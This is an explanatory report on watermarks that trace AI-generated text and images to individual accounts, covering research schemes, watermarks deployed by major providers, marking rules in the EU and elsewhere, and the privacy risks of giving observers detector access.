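Many decoders return a string of bits even for text that a person wrote. If 180 million accounts each have a unique 28-bit number, about two thirds of all possible strings belong to an account, so a random string would usually match one. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports "catastrophic" false positive rates in existing decoders based on error correction, and attributes them to designs that treat decoding a message as equivalent to detecting a watermark.

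A provider can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong message by reserving some of the bits as check bits, which are computed from the rest of the message, so that a random string rarely passes the check. According to *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), k check bits leave a chance of about 2^−k of accepting a wrong message. Twenty check bits reduce that chance to about one in a million, but they lengthen a 28-bit account number to 48 bits. Park and colleagues recovered 48-bit messages from 58% of 200-token texts and 93% of 400-token texts. Check bits don't prevent someone from deliberately copying another account's mark.

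Another option is to read the message only if the text also carries a zero-bit mark common to all accounts, as in Fu and Russell's scheme. Park and colleagues set aside two of their ten layers for the zero-bit mark. With a 1% false positive rate for that mark, they recovered 71% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, compared with 90% when all ten layers carried the message.

Kim and colleagues' method first estimates the message, then tests the text for that message. After they replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, the method still detected 96.5% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked texts as marked.

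### Two keys for every bit

Cohen and colleagues show how to embed a message using any suitable zero-bit watermark. Each bit position has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Four-bit identifiers therefore need eight keys, which all accounts share. For the account with identifier 1011, the sampler uses the 1-key at positions 1, 3 and 4 and the 0-key at position 2.

The sampler works in blocks, each of which is a stretch of text with enough free choice to carry a detectable zero-bit mark. For every new block, it picks one of the four positions at random and marks the block with the account's key for that position. The detector later runs the ordinary zero-bit test on the whole text with all eight keys:

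| Position | Test with the 0-key | Test with the 1-key | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no mark | mark found | 1 |
| 2 | mark found | no mark | 0 |
| 3 | no mark | mark found | 1 |
| 4 | no mark | mark found | 1 |

If neither key at a position gives a match, the detector leaves that bit blank.

Identifiers for n accounts need about log₂ n bits, so the detector must test about 2 log₂ n keys. That is 8 keys for 16 accounts and 56 for 180 million. Doubling the number of accounts adds only two keys.

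A single block shows that the text came from the model, because one of the keys will match, but it gives only one bit of the identifier. If the detector finds only the 1-key of position 3, eight of the 16 possible accounts still fit. Identifying the account takes at least one block for every position. Since the sampler picks positions at random, some come up repeatedly before others come up at all. Covering four positions takes 8.3 blocks on average, and covering 28 takes about 110. Cohen and colleagues' formula requires L(ln L + λ) blocks to cover L positions with a failure probability of at most e^−λ, which is about 222 blocks for 28 positions and a 1% failure probability.

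A stronger underlying watermark allows shorter blocks. The earlier green-list example needed 60 tokens per block for a 1% false positive rate. At that length, 110 blocks would take 6,600 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Janas and colleagues cite a comparison from Qu and colleagues in which Cohen and colleagues' method recovered 88.8% of 16-bit messages from 200 tokens, but only 27.2% of 32-bit messages.

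Qu and colleagues object that deleting a single sentence can remove a whole block and the bit it carried. In a long text, other blocks will probably carry the same bit, but a short text may have no other copies. However, the blocks can be in any order and come from different conversations, so the provider can still trace a document that a user has assembled from many answers. Cohen and colleagues' proof also covers users who choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers, which earlier proofs did not.

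### When accounts pool their outputs

Suppose two customers with the identifiers 1011 and 1101 combine their outputs into one document:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled document | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

At positions 2 and 3, the document may contain blocks with either key or both. Cohen and colleagues' basic procedure returns 0 if it finds both, so a thorough mixture gives 1001. A different selection of blocks could give 1111. Both of these identifiers differ from the two customers' own and may belong to someone else. The customers cannot change positions 1 and 4, because neither of them has any text with the 0-key there.

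A fingerprinting code prevents such false accusations by giving each account a much longer identifier, called a codeword. The standard example is a film distributor who sends each reviewer a copy with slight differences in its scenes. If a copy leaks, the distributor can use the differences to trace it, even if several reviewers spliced their copies together. As long as no more than c accounts collude, tracing identifies at least one of them and no innocent account, except with negligible probability. It is not guaranteed to identify all of them, since they could publish the output of just one account.

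Two colluders with long random codewords illustrate why this is possible. Their codewords agree at about half the positions, and the pooled document must contain the shared bit there. At every other position, the document matches one of the two codewords. At least one colluder's codeword therefore matches the document at at least about 75% of the positions, while an innocent account's codeword matches at about 50%. Larger groups require a more elaborate choice of codewords, but tracing still means finding codewords that match the document more often than expected by chance.

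The length of the code grows with the square of the number of colluders. If c accounts contribute equally to a document, the evidence against each one is only about 1/c as strong. Halving the strength of the evidence quadruples the number of positions needed, as it did the number of tokens in the green-list example. The best-known code, by Gábor Tardos, has a length of 100c² ln(n) × λ, where n is the number of accounts and a larger λ makes errors rarer. For 180 million accounts, 100c² ln(n) is about 7,600 with two colluders and about 30,400 with four.

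Cohen and colleagues use a variant that tolerates missing bits. The number of blocks it needs is proportional to c² log²(c) × log(n) × λ, so it grows slightly faster than c². They say the code's length includes a "very large" constant. If each of 7,600 positions needed only one block of 60 tokens, the text would have to be about 456,000 tokens long, the length of several novels. Cohen and colleagues mention another code that seems much shorter, but they give no concrete length for it.

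Tracing also takes longer when accounts may have colluded. The detector can still extract the codeword quickly, but it must then compare that codeword with every account's, which takes longer as the number of accounts grows. Comparing two strings of bits takes far less work than testing a text with another key, and an investigator who already has a list of suspects can check only those.

The guarantee holds only if the underlying zero-bit watermark is undetectable in the strict sense that Christ and colleagues defined. Otherwise, colluders might tell which blocks carry the same key and keep only those, leaving the detector with very few bits. For other marks, including green lists and Aaronson's method, Cohen and colleagues prove a much weaker result, which requires the document to contain nearly all the text that the model ever produced for the colluders. They suspect that their construction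 would still be useful with such marks, but they have not proved it.

The watermark also has to survive whatever the colluders do to the text. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Christ and colleagues' scheme, but only for blocks copied word for word, so a paraphrased block may no longer count.

### Messages in images

Images have much more room for a message than short texts do. Jiang and colleagues, whose detector attributes an image to the user with the closest 64-bit string, also studied how to choose the strings. Users with similar strings are easy to confuse, so each new user should get a string that differs as much as possible from all the existing ones. Finding the best string is called the farthest string problem, and no fast exact method is known. One exact algorithm took more than eight hours to choose 16 strings.

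Jiang and colleagues therefore use an approximation. The first user gets a random string. For each later user, the software looks for a string that agrees with every existing one in at most m bits. It starts from a random string and makes a limited number of changes. If it finds none that works, it raises m by one and tries again. With 100,000 users, any two strings differ in about 14 bits or more, judging by their figures. If all the strings were random, the closest pair would probably differ in only about eight bits.

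Because of this spacing, the correct user is always the closest match once an image has passed the detection threshold of 58 matching bits. Such an image has at most six wrong bits, so it differs from every other user's string in at least eight places.

With 100,000 users and unedited images, the detector correctly attributed more than 94% of each user's images, and at least 98% for more than 99.9% of users. It flagged almost none of the 1,000 images that were not AI-generated.

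Jiang and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, blur, noise, and changes of brightness and contrast. Average attribution rates stayed high unless the processing noticeably damaged the image. Under JPEG compression, they fell sharply only at quality settings below 40 out of 100, where the images lost much of their quality. After light compression, at a setting of 90, the users with the lowest attribution rates did better with the carefully spaced strings than with random ones. Hashing the user ID is the easiest way to assign strings, but it is not the most accurate, because the resulting strings are effectively random.

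When Jiang and colleagues lengthened the strings from 64 to 80 bits, the average attribution rate fell slightly, probably because the neural networks that write and read the mark were less accurate with longer strings. Taking a majority vote over several images from the same user raised the average rate from 99.8% to 100.0%.

### What else a message can carry

A message can record something other than a person's identity. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) lists model versions and timestamps, and Guo and colleagues add the serving instance, the particular running copy of the model. They have in mind companies that run a model privately and want to find out which insider misused it.

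Four bits can distinguish 16 model versions, and 12 bits can give the date for about 11 years. Adding a 28-bit account number and 20 check bits makes a 64-bit message. Park and colleagues recovered 64-bit messages from 89% of 500-token texts but only 26% of 200-token texts. Anyone with access to the decoder could read the account, version and date from a recovered message.

A provider could save space by writing only the account number and looking up the rest in its own records, but the number doesn't show which of the account's requests produced the text. The message could also identify something less specific than an account, such as a deployment. A company with 1,000 deployments needs only 10 bits to tell them apart, and Park and colleagues recovered 12-bit messages from 98% of 100-token texts.

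## Which watermarks are in use today, and who may query their detectors?

The account-level schemes described so far come from research papers. As of late 2026, the watermarks in large AI companies' products are coarser. Detecting one shows that a certain company's model, or a model using a certain technology, was probably involved. No major provider has publicly confirmed that its watermarks identify accounts.

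Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI login can test a picture for SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, but only approved organisations can test a paragraph for the watermarks in Claude's or ChatGPT's text.

| Marked content | What a positive result shows | Who may query the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text, worldwide | Claude was probably involved | Eligible organisations, in private preview |
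| ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API text if the customer opts in | An OpenAI model was probably involved | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Gemini's text | A Google model was probably involved | Google's public detector does not accept text |
| Images, video and audio marked by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | A model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
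| OpenAI's images and audio | The file came from an OpenAI tool | Anyone, through OpenAI's own website |

### Claude's text

Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 marks its text with a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has since added the mark to older models, and the marked models now range from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or two other settings that restrict which tokens the model can sample.

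The mark appears in text from the chat app, the coding tool and the API, and in text from Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A reply from a shop's customer-service bot built on Claude therefore carries the same kind of mark as an essay from the chat app. The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. This rules out both methods of attribution described above, because an account number in the watermark would reveal information about the user, and a key tied to one customer would identify that customer to anyone with the key mapping. The statement is the company's own, but it is specific and covers the watermark itself as well as the results that the detector displays.

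Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. So can selected companies that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with EU law. A university could apply, but a student it accused of using Claude does not belong to any of these groups. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

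Files are easier to check because Anthropic offers everyone a free tool that reads the C2PA note attached to those Claude generates. That note does not identify the user either.

### ChatGPT's text

OpenAI started marking text later. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) described OpenAI's watermarking as focused mainly on images and audio. OpenAI announced a text watermark on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is rolling out its watermark cautiously.

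*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenAI also intends to open-source the technology.

The method is called textGrain. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives an example from textGrain's first author, Li Xiang. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average probability of "warm" over all the keys is still 50%.

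Under any single key, though, the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to about 0.88 bits. textGrain measures this loss and keeps it within a fixed budget. Aaronson's Gumbel-max rule is deterministic under a given key, so it would lose the full bit.

OpenAI's detector, set for a 1% false positive rate, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. In another test with 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

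These figures apply only to detecting whether an OpenAI model was involved. Picking out one account among a million would require a far stricter threshold, which would lower the detection rate.

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's detector, and the company decides case by case. It has kept the tool off the public web because the tool could miss marks or produce false positives. According to Rijo, the result shows whether the tool found OpenAI's mark, but not who generated the text or what that person wrote to the chatbot.

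This assurance is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only what the tool displays. A provider could test a separate key for every account internally and still show outside users a plain yes or no. OpenAI has not said that it does this, but its description of the detector does not rule it out.

Mistral, a French AI company, published a text watermark on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a version of the Gumbel-max method with several hidden sets of keys, and reports that its detector finds 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The sets of keys are meant to keep the model's answers varied, so a provider can have many keys without tying any of them to a customer.

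### Gemini's text and the open-source version

Google built SynthID-Text, a watermark for generated text, into Gemini in 2024. The watermark's developers believed this was the first large-scale deployment of such a watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google's public detector accepts images, video and audio but not text, so someone who suspects that Gemini wrote an email cannot test it there.

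The method is public, and Google points developers to a production-grade version in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used code library. This software cannot test Gemini's text without Google's keys. But a company that runs an open model can use the software with its own keys, and it could assign each customer a different key without telling them.

### Images, video and audio

Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that Google was opening its SynthID Detector. Journalists, media professionals and researchers had been testing it since 2025. The detector checks for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Apple is due to join soon, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

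The detector reports either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments contain the watermark. A negative result is weak evidence that a file is not AI-generated, because the file may come from a company that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. Google says the detector can, very rarely, flag a file that never had a watermark.

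Google's SynthID Detector has daily limits, and users may not check files in bulk with software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google deletes each upload after returning the result, but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.

Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google told Simons that there is no other way to use the site. Anyone checking a sensitive photograph therefore has to do so under an account with one of these companies.

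OpenAI has its own public page for checking files. OpenAI's images carry a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata, while its audio carries only the watermark. OpenAI says the page does not identify who created a file. In its *EU AI Act* guidance, OpenAI refers customers to a separate service, the Content Provenance API, for automated checks.

Simons notes that Gemini can recognise only the SynthID marks from Google's own tools, and that OpenAI's page can recognise only those from OpenAI. The two companies' marks therefore probably differ in their key or message. If so, this is the same technique as account-level attribution, applied to companies instead of accounts.

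The image watermark could be more specific than that, since Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on SynthID-Image discusses marks that carry a message. Rijo cites the paper's test results for SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.72% of marks after the most damaging edit tested, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The public detector shows only its two results, so users cannot tell whether the mark in a file also contains a message.

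By May 2026, Google had counted more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos, and people now make about a million checks a day across its tools.

### The EU's marking rules

Most of the new text watermarks exist because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

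The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* contains the details. The final version is dated 10 June and is voluntary, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. A company can comply with Article 50 without following the Code, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

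In the Code, "will" marks a measure that signatories must take, and market surveillance authorities monitor whether they do. "Encouraged" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks an option.

| Subject | Required ("will") | Optional ("encouraged" or "may") |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | State whether AI generated or altered the file, with a digital signature | Add the system's name, the company's name and the time; possibly the model version |
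| Watermark | Mark all content except very short text | Build the mark into the model, so that other companies' products inherit it |
| Logs and fingerprints | If used, cover outputs only and limit how long they are kept | Use them at all |
| Detector | Provide it free of charge | Limit text-watermark checks to verified expert users |
| Uploaded content | Delete it immediately after the check | Let users submit a version that does not reveal the meaning |

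Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. It acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

OpenAI's 80% detection rate at that length shows why. In the earlier green-list example, tracing an average text took 200 tokens with 1,000 keys, but 350 with a million. A text just long enough to need a watermark under the Code may therefore be too short to trace to one account on a large service.

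### Who gets access under the Code

If the general public may see a system's output, its detector must also be open to the public. Text watermarks are the main exception. Because their detection results can be misleading, a signatory may restrict access to their detectors to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The Code's examples are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups.

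Signatories must give such users access, subject to suitable controls. The restriction must also end once more reliable detectors become the state of the art. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely follows the Code's.

The same groups must always get free access with no limit on requests. A signatory that caps daily requests on its public website would have to offer these groups another means of access. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people for heavy use if their detector is expensive to run.

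Police with this kind of access have a detector but no key mapping, so they are not internal observers in the sense used here. If a provider uses one key for all its customers, a positive result shows only that the provider's model was probably involved.

The Code also requires signatories to treat uploads as privacy-sensitive and delete them immediately after checking for marks. They may use uploads for other purposes only in narrow cases, such as security. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. A fingerprint kept for 24 hours, like Google's, could qualify if it serves that purpose, but a copy of the file could not.

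Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* confirms the date. They could, for example, forward each query to the relevant company's detector, or use a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that identifies which detector to use. With a signpost, anyone could see which detector to use for a text, and so in most cases which provider the text came from, even if only experts could run the full test.

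### Could a provider embed account numbers under the Code?

The Code does not require a watermark to identify an account. The watermark has to show that the signatory's system generated or altered the content, and a zero-bit watermark with one key for all customers can do that. The additional details the Code encourages describe the company, the system and the time.

The Code does not expressly forbid account-level watermarks either. It recommends leaving privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata, but makes no such recommendation for watermarks. EU data protection law does limit them, because it treats an account number that a provider can link to a person as personal data. The provider would need a legal basis for putting that number in every output.

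Under one of the Code's transparency rules, if a watermark contains additional information, signatories "will incorporate such information into the detection results". Read literally, this would require a provider to show an embedded account number to whoever ran the check. The detector must also comply with data protection law, which would often prevent this. Separate keys might avoid the conflict, because the watermark would contain no message and the account information would be in the provider's key mapping.

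Replacing old detectors could also be difficult for a provider with account keys. A new detector must still recognise content marked earlier, so the provider could not discard the old keys. If it stopped offering its detector, for example because it was closing down, it would have to make the detector available to the authorities. That could mean handing over every customer's key, though not necessarily the record of which customer had which key.

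The Code limits logging more explicitly than watermarking. A provider that records outputs to recognise them later must give users some control over what it stores and for how long, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources. The Code also states that this option creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts.

### California, China and India

Rules outside the EU go further in requiring identifiers. None of the three sets of rules below requires a mark to name the user, but under each, a provider could use its own records to link the identifier to a user.

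| Rules | In force since | What the required identifier names | Hidden mark for plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for existing systems | No identifier required, only that AI was involved | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | The provider and system, plus a "unique identifier" | No |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | The provider and the piece of content | No, metadata in files only |
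| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | The service's computer resource | No |

California's AI Transparency Act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that new transparency rules took effect in California and Europe in the same week. Providers must, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, put a hidden disclosure in each file that gives, directly or through a link, the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

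The Act does not define the unique identifier any further. A random number for each file would seem to meet the requirement. If the provider recorded which account generated the file with each number, it could still trace the file to that account.

Providers must also offer a free public detector, which must not display "personal provenance data". That term covers personal information and any device or service details that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The legislators evidently expected some files to contain such data. Under the EU Code, by contrast, detectors are supposed to show additional information in a watermark unless data protection law prevents it.

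China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. It is stored in the file's metadata, so a paragraph copied out of the file loses it. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

The reference number identifies a piece of content, so tracing it to a person depends on the provider's records. Chinese rules on synthetic media already require providers to verify users' real identities. Providers may, under certain conditions, give users who ask a file without the visible label, but must keep a record for at least six months of who received it. Together with these records, a label that contains no name could therefore still lead to a verified person.

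India's rules apply to realistic synthetic audio and video as well as images. Services that generate such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or another technical record of its origin, including a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. The identifier's stated purpose is to identify the computer resource used to make the material, so it points to the service rather than the customer. Services must not let anyone remove the identifier.

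Under the Indian rules, services must warn users that their identity may be disclosed to a victim if they misuse the service, where the law allows it. The service would have to get that identity from its account records, since the required identifier does not contain it.

### Has any provider confirmed account-level watermarks?

No major provider has confirmed that its watermarks identify individual accounts. Anthropic denies that Claude's text carries such a watermark. OpenAI's descriptions of its detectors and the results of Google's public tool are consistent with each company using one mark for all its customers, but they do not rule out more specific marks.

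The lack of public disclosure is weak evidence that nobody uses account-level watermarks. They can look the same to a reader as ordinary watermarks, and a detector that returns only yes or no can hide the difference. A company that watermarks its own model's outputs to trace staff leaks would have good reason to keep this secret, and it could build the system from open-source software.

Regulators can find out more directly. Signatories of the EU Code must give market surveillance authorities access to their marking and detection systems, and documentation of how they comply, if the authorities make a reasoned request. An authority could use that access to check whether a provider assigns keys or messages by account. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might not learn all the details.

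## What does detector access let an observer learn that provider logs do not?

Whether a police force or newspaper can learn about one account from a watermark depends on how the provider assigned its keys and what it gives the observer. "Detector access" can mean a yes-or-no answer, a score, the key or decoder, or the key mapping.

### What each kind of access reveals

The observer uploads a text to the provider's service, which reports whether it found the mark. If the service also returns a score, the observer can see how strong the evidence is and apply a stricter threshold than the provider's before accusing anyone. However, *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), points out that detailed feedback also helps an attacker refine changes to a text.

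Someone who has the key can run the detector on their own computer, with no daily limit and without anyone else seeing which texts they test. The provider cannot take back a key that they have copied. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) notes that a person who wants to check a text may not want to share it with whoever runs the detector. A newspaper with a leaked document, for example, may want to keep it private. But the same privacy would hide an authority's searches from the provider and everyone else.

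An observer needs a decoder to read an account number embedded in a watermark. Zhao and colleagues define separate keys for writing a watermark, detecting it and decoding its message, but many schemes use the same key for two or all three of these tasks. A provider that shares a key for detection may therefore also let the observer read account numbers.

The key mapping supplies the customer's name, but without a key or decoder it is only a list of customers.

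The following table shows what an observer can learn from each combination, assuming that the texts are long enough and that accounts keep the same keys or numbers.

| The observer has | Was the provider's model used? | Did one account generate both outputs? | Which account was it? | Can the observer follow it over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, a score or the key, where all accounts share one key | Yes | No | No | No |
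| One combined answer or score for all account keys | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, without a name |
| One account's key, without the name | Only if that account used it | Yes, for that account | No | Yes, without a name |
| All account keys, or a decoder for account numbers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, without a name |
| All account keys or a decoder, plus the key mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
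| The key mapping alone | No | No | No | No |

When all customers share a key, an observer learns nothing more about accounts by repeatedly querying the detector than by querying it once. A mapping from keys to accounts wouldn't help either, because it would have a single entry for all customers. Going by Anthropic's description, Claude's text belongs in the table's first row.

The "sometimes" entries are less obvious. Even a detector that answers only "yes" or "no" can sometimes reveal whether two anonymous texts came from the same account. Suppose a provider gives each of its million accounts a key and tests every text against all of them, using the threshold of 5.61 calculated earlier. An observer has two anonymous texts of 400 tokens, each with 65% green tokens under the key of the account that generated it. Each scores 6.0 and gets a "yes". The observer then joins the two texts and tests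 the result. If one account generated both, the combined text scores about 8.5 under that account's key, and the answer is still "yes". If two accounts did, 260 tokens are green under each account's key in its own text but only about 200 in the other, so the combined text scores about 4.2 under either key and the answer is "no".

The observer has now learned whether the texts share a source, although the service was supposed to show only whether the provider's model was involved. This works if the detector gives the whole text one score per key. A detector that scored each passage separately would return "yes" whether or not the texts shared a source.

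An observer who has the keys can test two texts against each key, and if the same key matches both, they probably came from the same account. If 95% of an account's texts pass the threshold, both texts will pass in about 90% of pairs. A message decoder can also be used to link outputs. In Jiang and colleagues' image scheme, someone who has only the decoder could compare the strings from two images without a list of the users' strings.

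An observer with the keys may be able to link an account to a name without the record that maps keys to accounts. If a key matches a column signed by a known journalist, a later anonymous text that matches the same key probably came from the same account. One signed text can be enough to make this link, although several people may share the account.

The two methods of attribution also differ in how much a provider has to disclose. If each account has its own key, the provider can give an investigator only the suspect's key. An investigator who is given a decoder that uses one key for everybody can read every customer's account number.

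### From one investigation to continuous monitoring

Aremu and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate watermarks as a monitoring tool and that regulators should govern them as one. Most security research on watermarks tests whether someone can remove the mark from an output or forge it. These tests leave out what an observer can learn by using the mark as intended on many outputs from the same account.

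The main example is an authority that receives detector access and the key mapping for a single investigation. Suppose the police want to trace a threatening letter, and the provider gives them the account keys and the mapping so they can find the account. If they keep the copies, they can test an anonymous leaflet the next month and a pseudonymous blog the next year. They can attribute every later output they come across, for as long as they have access and the accounts keep their keys. They don't have to ask the provider again, and the provider may never find out about the later tests.

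An observer can also use the same keys to trace older outputs. Under Jiang and colleagues' scheme, the provider chooses a user's string at registration, so an investigator could trace images made as early as the account's first day. Changing an account's key protects only later outputs, and only if the observer doesn't also receive the new key and mapping.

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* points out that identifiers in watermarks create lasting links between records in different systems. Providers therefore have to decide who may look up the person behind an identifier, how long to keep keys and mappings, and how to revoke expired identifiers. But the paper also recommends keeping records of old keys and detector versions so that people can still check old content. These aims conflict when each account has its own key, because a key that can verify an old text can also trace that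 text to the account.

Aremu and colleagues define monitoring as following an account's activity within the outputs that the observer has found. This excludes private chats, unpublished drafts and anything else the observer never collects. The observer will also miss some texts that are too short or too heavily edited to trace.

False matches also limit monitoring. Someone watching a single account tests only one key, but may test it on a million posts. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, each test then needs a false positive rate of one in 100 million, the same as when testing one text against a million keys. In the green-list example, that took about 350 tokens. Testing a million posts against a million keys takes a trillion comparisons, which raises the z-score threshold to about 7.65. An average text needs about 650 tokens to reach it. Essays and articles are often that long,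 but most social media posts are not.

The experiments only partly support the argument. In the 16-entity test, at least 96% of outputs were attributed correctly. This shows that repeated attribution is technically possible at that scale, because every query works the same way. The study did not follow any real accounts, and the scenario with the authority is hypothetical. Aremu and colleagues describe monitoring as "a capability we establish rather than observed misuse".

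They want developers to disclose how specific and long-lasting their key bindings are and who can use the detectors and mappings. They also want rules on who may authorise repeated attribution, for what purposes, and how the people affected can object. These rules would still be needed with stronger cryptography, because even an undetectable watermark, which outsiders cannot find without the key, lets a key holder attribute outputs.

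### What logs already show

Providers already log which account sent each request, so they may not need a watermark to monitor customers within their own service. These logs can contain far more information than a watermark, including prompts, the times of requests and all the answers that the user never published.

Provider logs don't show where an answer went after the user received it. Suppose a city employee asks a chatbot for an article criticising the mayor, then publishes it on a blog under a false name. The provider's logs may contain the request and the article, but not the fact that it appeared on the blog. Someone who has the blog post, the account keys and the mapping from keys to accounts can find the employee's account without seeing the logs.

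A provider with complete logs could also search its stored answers for the text of the blog post. If it finds an exact copy, it doesn't need a watermark. Zhao and colleagues list several disadvantages of recording everything a model generates. Such a record takes up a lot of storage, requires organisations to coordinate, and could expose private conversations. It also cannot cover open models that people run themselves. A watermark added during sampling has much the same weakness, because people who run the model can switch it off.

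The watermark therefore adds the least for a provider that keeps every answer. It adds more if the provider has deleted its logs, since the mark is still in the published text and the provider may still have the key. It adds the most for third parties. To use the logs, an authority has to ask the provider about each text, and each time the provider can check the legal basis, refuse or go to court. An authority that has its own copy of the keys and mapping doesn't have to ask.

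For a single investigation, a watermark lookup can be less intrusive than a search of the logs. The provider can run the lookup itself and tell the investigator only which account matched, without disclosing that person's prompts or other conversations.

### When attribution is the purpose

Another objection is that account-level marks exist for attribution, so restricting it would defeat their purpose. Aremu and colleagues agree that authorised attribution for a stated purpose is legitimate, but they are concerned that the same access can also be used to follow someone from one setting to another.

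Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims are unlikely to check its messages for a watermark. A dating site could detect the watermark and ban the bot, but the scammer would move to another site. If the watermark shows which account the bot uses, the model's provider can cut off its access, and the victims may have a basis for legal action.

Scam messages are short, but a victim usually has many of them. Thirty messages of 20 tokens each total 600 tokens, which would be enough to identify one account among a million if the mark were as strong as in the green-list example. The provider needs to run this search only once and doesn't have to share the keys.

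Attribution can also help a company audit its own AI system. Several AI agents, programs that each handle part of a task, may contribute to one report. If someone finds a serious error in it, the logs that show which agent wrote which passage may be missing or inaccessible. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent its own watermark key so that an auditor can identify the agent behind a passage from the report alone.

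The detector moves a window along the text and computes each agent's average score within it. It marks a boundary between passages where the highest-scoring agent's lead over the runner-up changes, then attributes each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Ordinary green-list watermarks with a separate key for each agent reached 79–83%. Two language models judging from the text alone stayed below 33%. Most of the improvement over guessing from the text therefore comes from giving each agent its own key rather than from this particular watermark.

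Knowing which agent wrote each passage also made it easier to find the agent responsible for a failure, though the improvement was smaller. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts, three standard methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4% of cases. The methods succeeded in 22–24% of cases with names recovered from the watermark, and in 33–54% with the original names left in place.

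These tests assume that all the agents cooperate and that the auditor is trustworthy. Tracing software within one company raises fewer privacy concerns than tracing customers. But if an agent works for only one employee, using its key to trace the agent's outputs also traces that employee's work.

Several companies may help answer one request, and each logs only its own part. Lavaur and François (2025), in *WaterLLMarks*, propose putting a mark in the user's prompt so that it can travel with the request from one service to the next. This mark traces requests, unlike the watermarks discussed so far, which trace the model's answers.

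The user's software computes a short fingerprint from the prompt and the user's secret key. It either puts the fingerprint in brackets before the prompt or hides it by swapping letters for lookalikes and changing the width of spaces. Each company that receives the request removes the fingerprint, then tries the keys it holds until one produces the same fingerprint. In the demonstration, a document service uses the match to decide which files the user may see, and a dashboard highlights requests from the same person.

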